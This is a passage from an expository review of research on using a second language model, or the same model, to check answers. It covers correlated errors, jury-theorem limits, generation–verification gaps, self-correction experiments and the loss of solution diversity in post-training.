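0.09 + 0.21r

At r = 0.8, both models are wrong on about 26 percent of questions. The second model is then wrong on 86 percent of the questions the first gets wrong, compared with 30 percent of all questions.

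How well a second model catches errors also depends on how often it gives the same wrong answer as the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had the second model work out its own answer and accept the first model's answer if the two matched. They found that the second model accepts a wrong answer when it has made the same mistake. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice among the three wrong options.

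The formula for accepted answers implies that matching answers are right 94 percent of the time if errors are independent and wrong choices are random. If r = 0.8 and the models give the same wrong answer in 60 percent of the cases where both are wrong, that falls to 81 percent. The gain over a single model drops from 24 points to 11, although each model is as accurate as before.

When two models are accurate, even a low correlation between their errors can make them fail together much more often than chance. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash for past stock prices. Both were right more than 90 percent of the time, but they failed together at over twice the chance rate. For two models that each err 10 percent of the time, failing together at twice the chance rate corresponds to a correlation of only 0.11. Kim and colleagues found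 that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors, even when they come from different companies, so choosing two strong models does not ensure that their errors are independent.

### Why a crowd of models is not a jury

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is the classic argument for voting. It assumes a choice between two options, one of them correct, and voters who are each independently right with the same probability, above one half. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right as the (odd) number of voters grows, and that probability approaches 1. If each voter is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 78 percent of the time with three voters and 95 percent of the time with fifteen.

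The weak premise is that the votes are independent. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, stresses that votes can be correlated even if the voters never communicate, because shared evidence, methods or ways of seeing a problem influence them all. This applies to two models trained on the same web pages.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the effect of a correlation r on the variance of the share of correct votes among n voters:

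p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r)

Independent voters would have a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Correlated voters therefore behave, by this measure, like a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number of voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Fifteen voters with r = 0.5 count as about 1.9 independent voters, and no number of voters with that correlation can count as more than 2. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses this effective number in a bell-curve approximation of the majority's accuracy. For these fifteen voters it gives about 73 percent, which is about three points higher than one model alone, although the approximation is rough for so few effective voters.

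Aksu proves that the accuracy of a very large vote depends on whether there are questions that the typical voter is more likely to get wrong than right. The effective number does not show whether such questions exist. Suppose voters are right 80 percent of the time on four-fifths of the questions, but only 30 percent of the time on the rest, which are misleading. Their average accuracy is 70 percent, and the correlation between their votes is 0.19. The majority of a very large group will get every ordinary question right and every misleading one wrong, so it is right 80 percent of the time. If voters were instead right 85 percent of the time on half the questions and 55 percent on the other half, their votes would also be correlated, but the majority of a large enough group would always be right.

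A problem that needs an unusual idea is misleading in this sense if most models choose the routine wrong answer. Adding votes then makes the wrong outcome more likely. Correlation between advisers also makes their unanimity weaker evidence that they are right. In the simulations of *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), each adviser was right 70 percent of the time. Fourteen independent advisers would all be wrong together on about one question in twenty million. When the correlation in the hidden variable behind their answers was 0.2, this happened on about one question in 2,000, and when it was 0.5, on about one in 66.

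Voting among reviewers has the same weakness. Suppose 90 percent of reviewers accept any given right answer, 60 percent accept any given wrong one, and 70 percent of the answers are right. Then 78 percent of the answers accepted by a single reviewer are right. A very large panel voting by majority accepts every answer, because most of its members accept each one, so only 70 percent of its accepted answers are right. Iyengar proves that, in general, a majority vote lowers the ceiling if it multiplies false acceptances by more than it multiplies correct ones. Model judges met this condition on one set of mathematics problems, where a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges, but not on a set of science questions.

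### When checking is easier than answering

Finding a whole number that solves x³ − 5x² − 12x − 14 = 0 takes some searching, but checking the answer 7 takes one line, since 343 − 245 − 84 − 14 = 0. A reviewer that could not have found the solution can still confirm it from the equation, whatever text it was trained on. An obscure birthday can't be checked this way. A reviewer that never learned the date has no basis for accepting the true one more often than a false one, so a equals b and the gain is zero.

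Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this difference into a quantity, the generation-verification gap. For a model f that writes answers and a reviewer g that scores them, it is

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

J is the average quality of the answers, û_g is the reviewer's score for an answer, and w turns the score into a weight. The first term is therefore the average quality when answers with better scores get more weight. If the reviewer only accepts or rejects, accepted answers get a weight of 1 and rejected answers get 0.

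Song and colleagues illustrate the gap with a problem about a babysitter who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. Three of five sampled answers correctly give $10. The reviewer accepts two of these and one wrong answer, so accuracy among the accepted answers is 66.7 percent, up from 60 percent, and the gap is 6.7 points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides this by the room for improvement. Here the room for improvement is 40 points, so the relative gap is one sixth. The correct answer that the reviewer rejects is the only one that calculates a wage per minute, while the two correct answers it accepts convert the minutes into a fraction of an hour.

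When a reviewer accepts or rejects answers to a single question, the gap equals the verifier gain. Over many questions the two can differ, because the verifier gain pools all the answers, while the gap compares answers to the same question. Suppose a model always gets one question right and another wrong, and the reviewer accepts only the answers to the first. The verifier gain is 50 points, but resampling would not improve the answer to either question.

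Whether a gap exists depends on the reviewer as well as the task. When Song and colleagues had models check their own answers to small Sudoku puzzles, which are easy to check by rule, only the largest models gained anything, apparently because the smaller ones could not carry out the check. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point at every model size. Song and colleagues argue that this is because a model needs the same knowledge to check a fact as to produce it.

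Davidson and colleagues show that this explanation is too strong. They trained open models on invented facts, and the models learned to recognize the facts before they could state them. This may be because a yes-or-no verdict requires choosing between only two options, while an answer has to be built from the whole vocabulary. With very little exposure to a fact, a model could do neither; with more, it could only recognize the fact; and with enough, most models could do both. Models have usually had very little exposure to an obscure person's birthday.

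Basketball scores from around 2013 are an intermediate case. GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but when checking scores, it accepted 80 percent of correct ones and rejected 88 percent of altered ones. If another model were also right half the time, 87 percent of the scores accepted by a reviewer with these rates would be correct. This estimate is probably too high, because the researchers supplied the altered scores, whereas another model's mistakes might be ones that GPT 5.4 shares. Such a reviewer would also let outdated claims through, because after Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer, the models gave that answer but still accepted the old one.

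### The price of a stricter reviewer

Many reviewers give a score, and the user sets the minimum an answer needs to pass. Raising the minimum rejects more wrong answers but also more right ones. For example, suppose the scores of wrong answers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of right answers follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation but a mean of 1.5.

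| Score needed | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accepted answers that are right, if 70% were right at first | The same, if 5% were right at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 7% | 81% | 9% |
| 1 | 16% | 31% | 91% | 19% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 69% | 97% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 93% | 99% | 72% |

A lenient reviewer is enough to make four out of five accepted answers right when right answers are common. But when only one in twenty is right, even a modest rate of false acceptance lets through more wrong answers than there are right ones. For more than 70 percent of the accepted answers to be right, the user has to set the acceptance threshold so high that the reviewer rejects 93 percent of the right answers. The model would then need an average of about 300 samples for each right answer the reviewer accepts.

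The table also assumes that all right answers tend to get the same scores. A reviewer that knows mostly routine methods may score unusual solutions lower, and this may not show in its average acceptance rate. Suppose 65 percent of a model's answers are right and familiar, 5 percent are right and unusual, and the reviewer accepts 95 percent of the familiar ones but only 25 percent of the unusual ones. Its overall acceptance rate for right answers is 0.9, and with b = 0.2 its gain is still 21 points. But the share of unusual solutions falls from 7 percent of all right answers to 2 percent of those accepted.

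Song and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on the answers it had itself accepted. Accuracy rose, but the chance that at least one of many samples was right fell. They suspect this happened because the model could not verify rare correct answers.

### A filter or a source of alternatives

If the first model never produces a right answer, p is zero and no accepted answer is right, however good the reviewer is. A reviewer that only filters answers can reject the routine wrong ones, which shows that something is missing, but only a model that also proposes answers can supply the missing idea.

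Coverage is the chance that at least one of several samples is right. Iyengar shows that it can fall far below what average accuracy suggests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, was right in 27 percent of its attempts at a set of 128 mathematics problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would give 96 percent coverage. Actual coverage was 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

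Adding samples from a second model raises coverage if that model does better on the problems the first still fails, even if it is less accurate overall. Suppose model A solves half the problems with probability 0.6 per sample and never solves the rest. Ten samples from A cover 50 percent of the problems. Model B solves every problem with probability 0.2 per sample, so its average accuracy is lower, but five samples from each model cover 83 percent. If B instead solved the problems A can solve with probability 0.4 and never solved the rest, its average accuracy would be the same, but adding it would not raise coverage. Real pairs may be closer to this second case. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the rates at which Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, which come from different companies, solved each problem.

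Someone still has to pick the right answer out of the ten. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that drawing more samples continues to produce rare correct solutions, but that majority voting does not pick them out. On the problems that only B can solve, the five-and-five mixture contains a right answer 67 percent of the time, and on average one of the ten samples is right. A reviewer with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2 that picks at random among the answers it accepts would end with a right one about a third of the time. A alone would solve none of these problems, but the selection still loses about half of those for which B supplied a right answer. An external check that never accepts a wrong answer, such as a proof checker given the right theorem, would lose only the right answers it failed to recognize.

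## Experiments in which a model checks its own answers

The simplest way to review a model's answer is to ask the same model to check it. In theory, this works when an answer is easier to check than to produce, and fails when the mistake comes from something the model never learned. Experiments broadly support this, but they also show that models are unusually likely to judge their own wrong answers correct.

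### Early hopes

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticizes its own answer and then writes a new one. According to the survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, such methods were based on the hypothesis that recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without outside help. Models struggled to correct their reasoning this way, and revision sometimes made results worse. Gains made with outside help don't contradict this finding. As *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) explains, a model that improves after a search or a program run has not shown that it can find its own mistakes. Rewriting an answer also gives the model another attempt, and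 Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, argue that many reported gains came from these extra attempts rather than deliberate correction.

*Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025) tested whether models could recognize factual errors they had written themselves. The models wrote true sentences, falsified one detail in each, for example by making a Scottish musician Irish, and then judged both versions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model, flagged 21.9 percent of its false sentences when it had to answer at once and 58.2 percent when it reasoned in writing first. The published figures imply that reasoning also raised the share of true sentences it wrongly flagged, from about 4 to 11 percent. The model caught more than 80 percent of the falsehoods about geography and companies but less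 than 40 percent of those about people and entertainment, and it did better on subjects that more people look up on Wikipedia. Because it wrote these falsehoods on request, they may differ from the ones it produces in ordinary use.

### Accepting one's own errors

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied six open-weight (publicly downloadable) vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models answered questions about images from five medical datasets. In a new conversation, each model then received the image, the question and its own answer, and judged whether the answer was correct.

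The models accepted 71.0 percent of their wrong answers, and the published averages imply that they accepted about 83 percent of their right ones. In the notation of the previous section, a is about 0.83 and b is 0.71, so acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by less than 1.2. Since the models answered 41 percent of the questions correctly, only about 45 percent of the accepted answers would be right.

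General leniency could explain such figures, so Jin and colleagues also had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without revealing which model wrote them. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the reviewer had written it, after adjusting for how lenient each reviewer was and how easily each model's errors passed in general. If a reviewer accepts 60 percent of other models' errors, a ratio of 2.32 means it accepts 78 percent of its own, and a ratio of 8.53 means 93 percent. A different model would have accepted fewer of these errors, but still many.

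A model that misreads a scan once apparently tends to misread it the same way again. When the models solved the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, 79.0 percent of the new answers repeated the old error or were compatible with it. This suggests that seeing a proposed answer is not the main reason the reviewer accepts wrong ones. To test whether the reviewer neglects the image, Jin and colleagues replaced each image with a similar one from the same dataset. After the swap, 66.4 percent of the false acceptances survived, as did 70.4 percent of the correct ones, so the image did influence the verdicts, but to nearly the same extent whether they were right or wrong.

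These errors persist when a model uses its own verdicts to decide what to revise. Jin and colleagues ran a five-round loop in which the model answered, judged its answer and used the verdict as feedback. Depending on the dataset, 66.9 to 96.0 percent of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong and accepted by the model, and only 1.5 to 5.9 percent were corrected. Average accuracy fell from 41.2 to 38.6 percent, so the loop changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

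Their repair, MirageCheck, uses the same model but asks it a narrower question. Suppose the model has accepted an answer that places a lesion in the left lung. The check has three steps:

1. The model solves the problem again without seeing that answer. If it now places the lesion in the right lung, it turns the difference into a neutral question, such as which side the lesion is on.
2. In a new conversation, the model sees only the image and this question, and records what the image shows.
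3. The model decides which of the two answers the recorded observation supports. The acceptance stands only if it supports the original answer.

In a comparison of methods, plain self-checking accepted 73 percent of wrong answers, slightly more than in the first analysis, and MirageCheck accepted 40 percent. Judging from the figures, MirageCheck also accepted fewer right answers, about 62 percent compared with 84 percent for plain self-checking. On the dataset of expert-level questions, MirageCheck was no better than plain self-checking at telling right answers from wrong ones, and rejected more of both. In the five-round loop, it kept average accuracy at 41.3 percent, which prevented the damage but hardly improved on the first answers.

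These models were small, with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights, and the task was especially hard to check. Jin and colleagues found false acceptance rates 22 to 34 percentage points lower on everyday images. Their results provide little direct evidence of how often a large model accepts its own errors in text.

### Asking the same question twice

A user can ask a model the same question again and see whether the answer changes, instead of asking it for a verdict on its first answer. Kalai and colleagues tested this on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with four frontier models. Each model answered every question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it kept the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

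The paper reports the accuracy and also a score that subtracts one point per error. The difference between the two is the error rate:

| Model | Right, without the check | Right, with the check | Wrong, without the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

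The check removed about two thirds of the errors of three models and one third of Claude's. Accuracy fell too, because a model abstains whenever it gets a question right once and wrong once. Suppose a model answers a question twice, independently, and each time has a 60 percent chance of giving the right answer and a 10 percent chance of giving each of four wrong ones. Both answers are right with probability 0.6², or 36 percent, and both are the same wrong answer with probability 4 × 0.1², or 4 percent. The check therefore cuts errors from 40 to 4 percent and right answers from 60 to 36 percent.

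On a test that counts only right answers, the check therefore lowers every model's score. Kalai and colleagues next added the scoring rule to each question. When an error lost as many points as a right answer earned, GPT-5 scored 0.18 without the check, up from 0.05 when the question didn't include the penalty. The check raised this to 0.30. When there was no penalty, abstaining could not improve the score, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. Used this way, the second answer improved every model's score at every penalty. The models still answered too often when the penalty was high. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by always abstaining.

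In the no-penalty results, picking the better of two answers to the same question raised accuracy by only 1 or 2 points. A second answer helps identify the questions a model cannot answer reliably, but it is much less useful for finding the right answers.

A model that abstains often isn't necessarily too cautious. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2 percent of the questions when given no scoring rule. When told to make its best guess, it answered nearly all of them, but only about 9 percent of the additional answers were right. Its abstentions had therefore prevented many fabrications and few right answers.

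### Errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues developed a finer measure of disagreement in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). The method draws several answers, groups them by meaning so that differences in wording don't count, and calculates

H = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of the probability that falls in group c. If ten equally weighted samples split 4, 3 and 3 among three birthdays, H is 1.09, which suggests guessing. If all ten give the same date, H is 0, whether or not the date is right, and drawing more samples doesn't help if the model always gives that date.

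The SimpleQA results give a rough idea of how common repeated fabrications are. With the check in place, the models still gave wrong answers to between 9 and 20 percent of all questions because both attempts agreed. Some of these matches were probably coincidences, so fewer errors would survive a third or fourth sample. Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest share of surviving errors. It had already declined about a third of the questions without the check, so it may have withheld its least stable guesses, leaving errors that it tended to repeat. Comparing a new answer with the old one worked even less well in the medical image tests. Jin and colleagues' comparison of methods implies that it let through about 90 percent of wrong answers, more than plain self-checking did.

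Models also repeat fabrications inside their reasoning. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, gave six reasoning models graph-coloring problems with eight points and four colors. One version listed links between numbered points, and the other described friendships among people who refuse to wear the same color shirt as a friend. For nearly every model, the most common mistake was to call a solvable problem impossible, and the reasoning often relied on a link that the problem did not contain.

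A smaller, hypothetical case shows how an invented link leads to that verdict. Suppose there are two colors, and the only links join point 1 to points 0, 2 and 3. Coloring point 1 red and the others blue solves the problem. If the model adds a link between points 2 and 3, then points 1, 2 and 3 all need different colors, so the model concludes that the problem is impossible. As in the dissertation example, the reasoning is valid but one premise is invented. Here the fabrication also makes the model give up on a solvable problem.

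Heyman and Zylberberg counted how many of the false "impossible" verdicts would have been right if the invented links had existed. The share ranged from 15 of 16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the friendship version to 17 of 143 for Grok 3 Mini at its low reasoning setting on the numbered version.

The models tended to invent the same links, most often between the last two points, 6 and 7 (George and Heather in the friendship version). To test whether this invented link caused the mistakes, Heyman and Zylberberg built 400 solvable problems that lacked the link and would be impossible with it. Almost every model made more mistakes on these than on other solvable problems with the same numbers of links. Asking the same model again, or asking another model, could therefore produce the same invented link.

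An invented link contradicts the prompt, unlike a made-up birthday, so a program could catch it by comparing the reasoning with the list of real links. Longer reasoning also helped. At their highest reasoning settings, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini made no mistakes on the numbered version, and 2 and 5 mistakes, respectively, in 2,500 attempts on the friendship version. On harder problems with twelve points, they again made mistakes in up to a few percent of attempts, and most of their false "impossible" verdicts involved invented links.

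### Finding the wrong step

To correct itself, a model must notice that an answer is wrong, find where the reasoning failed, and replace the faulty part. Samanta and colleagues tested these abilities separately in eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, using mathematics, science and common-sense questions. In their method, the model writes its reasoning one complete step at a time. If the answer is wrong, the model names the first faulty step. Software then deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there.

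When the researchers told the models which answers were wrong, the method achieved a "self-correction lift" of 15 to 31 percent. Locating the error precisely mattered, because new attempts succeeded 2.7 times as often when the remaining text was free of errors as when it still contained the first mistake. Models located errors better in separate steps than in an ordinary chain of thought, and larger models generally located them more precisely. However, the researchers had no human labels for the first error and relied on the combined judgment of three Claude models.

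The gains were much smaller when the models had to notice their errors themselves. They corrected 10.8 percent of the initially wrong answers and spoiled 3.9 percent of the initially right ones. At these rates, self-checking improves accuracy only if the model was initially right less than 73 percent of the time. A model that is right half the time gains about 3.5 percentage points, while one that is right 90 percent of the time loses about 2.4.

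Repeated checking makes false rejection worse. An answer leaves the loop when the model accepts it, so the model has already rejected many of the right answers that remain. Samanta and colleagues found that the share of right answers accepted fell sharply over successive rounds. They also had the model answer separate questions about each fact and calculation without seeing its original answer, but this raised the share of errors caught only from 55 to 59 percent.

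Stronger models are not always better at correcting themselves. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper hypothesizes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which is plausible because they already avoid the mistakes that are easiest to fix. If so, self-correction will become less useful as models improve, unless they also get better at checking.

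### A second attempt at something new

Reflection can also fail to correct a conservative habit. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models for new questions in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions whose obvious answers are wrong. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. People tend to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The models had to invent questions or find existing trick questions that were not in the published tests.

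Only 59 of the 256 first attempts, or 23 percent, met the rules. Many of the others copied or slightly altered questions from the published tests. The researchers then had each model explain why its questions had failed, write advice for itself and try again, which raised the share that met the rules to 44 percent. Of the new attempts that failed, 85.4 percent had the same kind of fault as before, compared with the 74.7 percent expected by chance from the mix of faults.

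Retrying without reflection worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice, which suggests that much of the gain came from trying again. The models improved least where they had the most freedom. The valid share rose from 17 to 28 percent when they had to invent questions, but from 29 to 60 percent when they could look for existing ones. Reasoning models improved no more than the others.

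In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads and stated that it was not in the test, although it is. After reflecting, the model chose the same riddle again and gave the same justification. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) similarly found that a model's explanation of its error can conflict with its accuracy and confidence in separate sessions. A fluent explanation of a mistake is therefore weak evidence that the model will avoid it next time. Weatherhead and colleagues used three models as judges, which agreed only moderately with human raters, so the exact success rates are uncertain.

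### Tasks that reward self-checking

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* argues that researchers should ask which tasks benefit from self-correction, not whether it works in general. Self-correction is most promising on tasks where the prompt itself can expose the error. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted mistakes in solutions to mathematics problems and had models continue from there. All the models recovered from some of the mistakes, including models whose developers had not advertised training them to do so. One model wrote that "the problem states that the discount is 30%, not 50%." The planted mistakes still meaningfully reduced the accuracy of every model except DeepSeek-R1.

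Models may correct planted mistakes more easily than ones they make themselves. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) cites Tsui (2025), who found that models correct errors from an outside source more readily than their own and called this the "self-correction blind spot." Tsui attributes it to training examples that contain too few corrections, and found that adding the word "Wait" prompts models to correct more of their own errors. This suggests that some self-checking failures come from habit, which a developer can change more easily than a gap in knowledge.

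Self-checking can also help with facts that a model has partly learned or partly forgotten. Davidson and colleagues found that models recognize facts before they can state them. When the researchers continued training the models on unrelated facts, the models soon lost most of their ability to state the original facts, but recognition declined more slowly and leveled off higher. The advantage of recognition can be large when the model compares two candidates. GPT 5.4 stated the basketball scores from around 2013 correctly half the time. Davidson and colleagues calculate that if the model were shown the true score and an altered one, it would accept only the true one 70 percent of the time, only the altered one 2.4 percent of the time, and both or neither in the remaining cases.

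This advantage shrinks when the wrong answer is close to the truth, as a model's own mistakes may often be. In tests on past music charts, models accepted a wrong song for a chart position more often if it had held that position in a neighboring week than if it was a random song from the top ten. Longer reasoning did not improve overall accuracy at checking facts in these experiments, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

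## Experiments on the range of solutions one model produces

Several groups have measured the range of solutions one model produces by asking it the same question many times and counting the different correct answers. Trained models usually give one or two. The studies reach different conclusions about which part of training causes this, and about whether the models can no longer produce the missing solutions or just rarely do.

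### Counting distinct correct answers

d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a benchmark in which a program checks each answer and also identifies its solution mode. It has five domains: coloring a graph, reaching a target number by arithmetic, writing short Python programs, solving algebra problems, and choosing ingredients under constraints. In the arithmetic and algebra problems, two modes are different routes to the same answer. In the graph and ingredient problems, they are different valid answers.

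The obvious measure would be the number of distinct correct answers in, say, eight samples, but it rises with accuracy. Suppose one model is right 10 percent of the time and splits its correct answers evenly between two solutions. Eight samples contain 0.67 distinct correct solutions on average. A second model is always right but gives one solution 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent. Its eight samples contain 1.57, although its correct answers are less varied. ModeBench therefore uses the chance that two correct answers, drawn at random, differ:

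diversity = 1 − Σ q_c²

Here q_c is the share of correct answers that belong to solution c. The first model scores 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5 and the second scores 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. The effective number of modes is 1 / (1 − diversity), which is 2 for the first model and 1.22 for the second.

To measure how training that rewards correct answers affects the diversity of solutions, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with three algorithms in each domain. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 before-and-after comparisons, as the theory predicts. The drop was steepest in Python, where the untrained model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way and the trained model solved as few as 22 that way.

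Seven frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, averaged between 1.17 and 1.47 effective modes. On one set of 128 graph problems, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were correct, but 95 percent of pairs of answers to the same problem had the same coloring. If the answers had been spread evenly over the valid colorings, about 19 percent of pairs would have matched. The seven models were tested only after training, so the results show that their answers cluster on a few solutions but not that rewarding correctness in training caused this.

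Asking more often helped little. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 480 problems 512 times each:

| Domain | Distinct correct solutions in 512 samples, by difficulty level | Known solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring | 1.7 to 2.6 | More than the model found |
| Algebra | 1.0 to 1.9 | At least 5 |
| Python | 1.3 to 3.8 | About 220 to 355 |
| Ingredients | 4.9 to 6.9 | 16 to 17 |

Increasing the number of samples from 256 to 512 added almost no solutions in algebra or the harder Python problems, and about two thirds of a solution in the ingredient problems.

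Part of this concentration comes from the test itself. The algebra prompts contained a hint about the order of operations, and without it two OpenAI models produced 0.2 to 0.9 more distinct solutions per eight correct answers. The results also depend on what counts as different. Swapping two colors throughout a graph can produce a new mode, but it takes no insight. ModeBench therefore measures how many correct options a user would see, and a model could score well without producing original ideas.

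### Recovering the missing solutions

Raising the temperature can bring back some solutions, but it also lowers accuracy, by an amount that varies by model. With its written reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 0.67 to 1.15 distinct solutions per eight samples as the temperature rose from 0 to 2, while its accuracy fell from 62 to 56 percent. For Kimi K3, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 cut accuracy from 97 to 21 percent, because most replies ran on until they hit the length limit.

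Another way to get more solutions is to add a second model. d'Aliberti and colleagues compared eight answers from one model with four answers from each of two models, for all 21 pairs of the seven frontier models. Every mixture covered more solutions than the average of its two models, by 0.12 to 0.27, but only 10 of the 21 covered more than both. They summarize the result by saying that a mixture covers more solutions than either model alone, which is a stronger claim than their detailed figures support.

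Splitting samples between two models is almost mathematically certain to beat the average of using each model alone. If the models give a certain solution with probabilities a and b per sample, eight samples from one model miss it with probability (1 − a)^8 or (1 − b)^8. Four samples from each miss it with probability (1 − a)^4 × (1 − b)^4, which is the geometric mean of the two single-model probabilities and so never larger than their ordinary average. The size of the gain, rather than its existence, therefore shows that the models favor somewhat different solutions. But a user who already has the more varied model of a pair would gain from adding the other in only about half of cases.

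Developers can also change the training, which ordinarily cannot reinforce a solution that has stopped appearing in the samples. The researchers' method, called replay, stores the first correct example of each solution mode that the model produces and keeps training on all the stored examples equally. With a model of half a billion parameters, replay raised the chance of at least one right answer in eight samples by 90 percent relative to a standard algorithm and multiplied the effective number of modes by 1.9, while lengthening training by only a few percent. Replay cannot add modes that the model has never produced.

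The same study tested whether the extra solutions are useful by withdrawing an option from each problem, such as a color or an ingredient, and checking whether any of four earlier correct answers still worked. Adding replay to the standard algorithm raised the share of problems with a surviving answer by about 20 percentage points for graph coloring, 10 for ingredients and 0.1 for algebra. Variety therefore helps when an option is lost, though replay gave the algebra models hardly any.

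### Where in training the variety goes

ModeBench isolates one kind of training, but finished models have gone through several. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions. They compared three lines that start from the same base model with 7 billion parameters:

- Think learned to imitate reasoning written by two other models, then went through preference training and correctness-rewarded training.
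- Instruct started from Think's imitation stage and went through the same kinds of training, with data from more sources and without the written reasoning.
- RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Each model answered every prompt 16 times, on 15 tasks from mathematics to story writing. The researchers converted the answers into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and measured diversity as the average distance between them. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

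| Line | Imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Imitation training reduced variety the most, and the narrower set of examples reduced it more than the broader one. Instruct even regained some of the variety that Think had lost at this stage. In theory, imitating one example of each of two solutions should bring their probabilities closer together, but two teacher models with similar tendencies may supply examples of only one.

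ModeBench compares only correct answers, while this average includes wrong ones, which may explain why the small loss in RL-Zero seems to contradict ModeBench. The RL-Zero models were still wrong on 39 to 50 percent of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, while Think was wrong on 7 percent. On the same problems, the Instruct line lost 37 percent of the base model's diversity to reinforcement learning, far more than its average loss across tasks.

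Karouzos and colleagues also tested how much of the diversity lost in training came from wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured diversity among all answers and among correct answers only. If the loss disappears in the second measurement, training has mainly removed mistakes. Among correct answers, 83 percent of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, 57 to 64 percent in mathematics, and 38 percent and less than 10 percent on two programming tests.

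A large part of the apparent loss of creativity in programming was therefore an improvement. But embeddings may miss some similarities between programs, because a comparison of program structure found that Think's correct programs were built alike. The remaining variety is also useful. Two versions of the model each answered about 49 percent of a set of algebra problems correctly, but voting over 16 samples added 15 percentage points for the version with more varied correct answers and 7 for the other.

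### Whether written reasoning suppresses variety

Models trained to reason step by step often give uniform answers, and making them answer without reasoning restores little of the variety. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting each Think model's reply with an empty reasoning block, so that the model answered directly. Accuracy fell by 8 to 32 percent on every checkable task reported. Variety recovered most on instruction following and stories, but only by about a sixth of the loss or less.

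This result is evidence against the idea that writing out the steps forces a model toward one answer each time. The tendency is in the weights and remains when reasoning is switched off. But Think acquired it while learning to imitate written reasoning, so the test does not rule out reasoning training as the cause. The test also put the models in an unfamiliar situation. It compared only final answers, so a model that reached the same answer by five different arguments would look completely uniform.

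d'Aliberti and colleagues found a more mixed pattern when they turned off reasoning in frontier models. The chance that two correct answers differ rose from 0.15 to 0.36 for Grok 4.3 and from 0.29 to 0.43 for Kimi K3. It fell from 0.23 to 0.15 for GPT-5.6 Sol and hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.8. All five models in the main comparison produced fewer distinct correct solutions overall, because they were right less often. Reasoning may narrow the correct answers of some models, then, but someone who turns it off to get more ideas will usually get fewer that work.

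### Sameness across models

A second model adds little if every model gives the same familiar answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 open-ended requests people had sent to a chatbot. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and analyzed 25 of the models in detail, using 50 responses from each model to each request.

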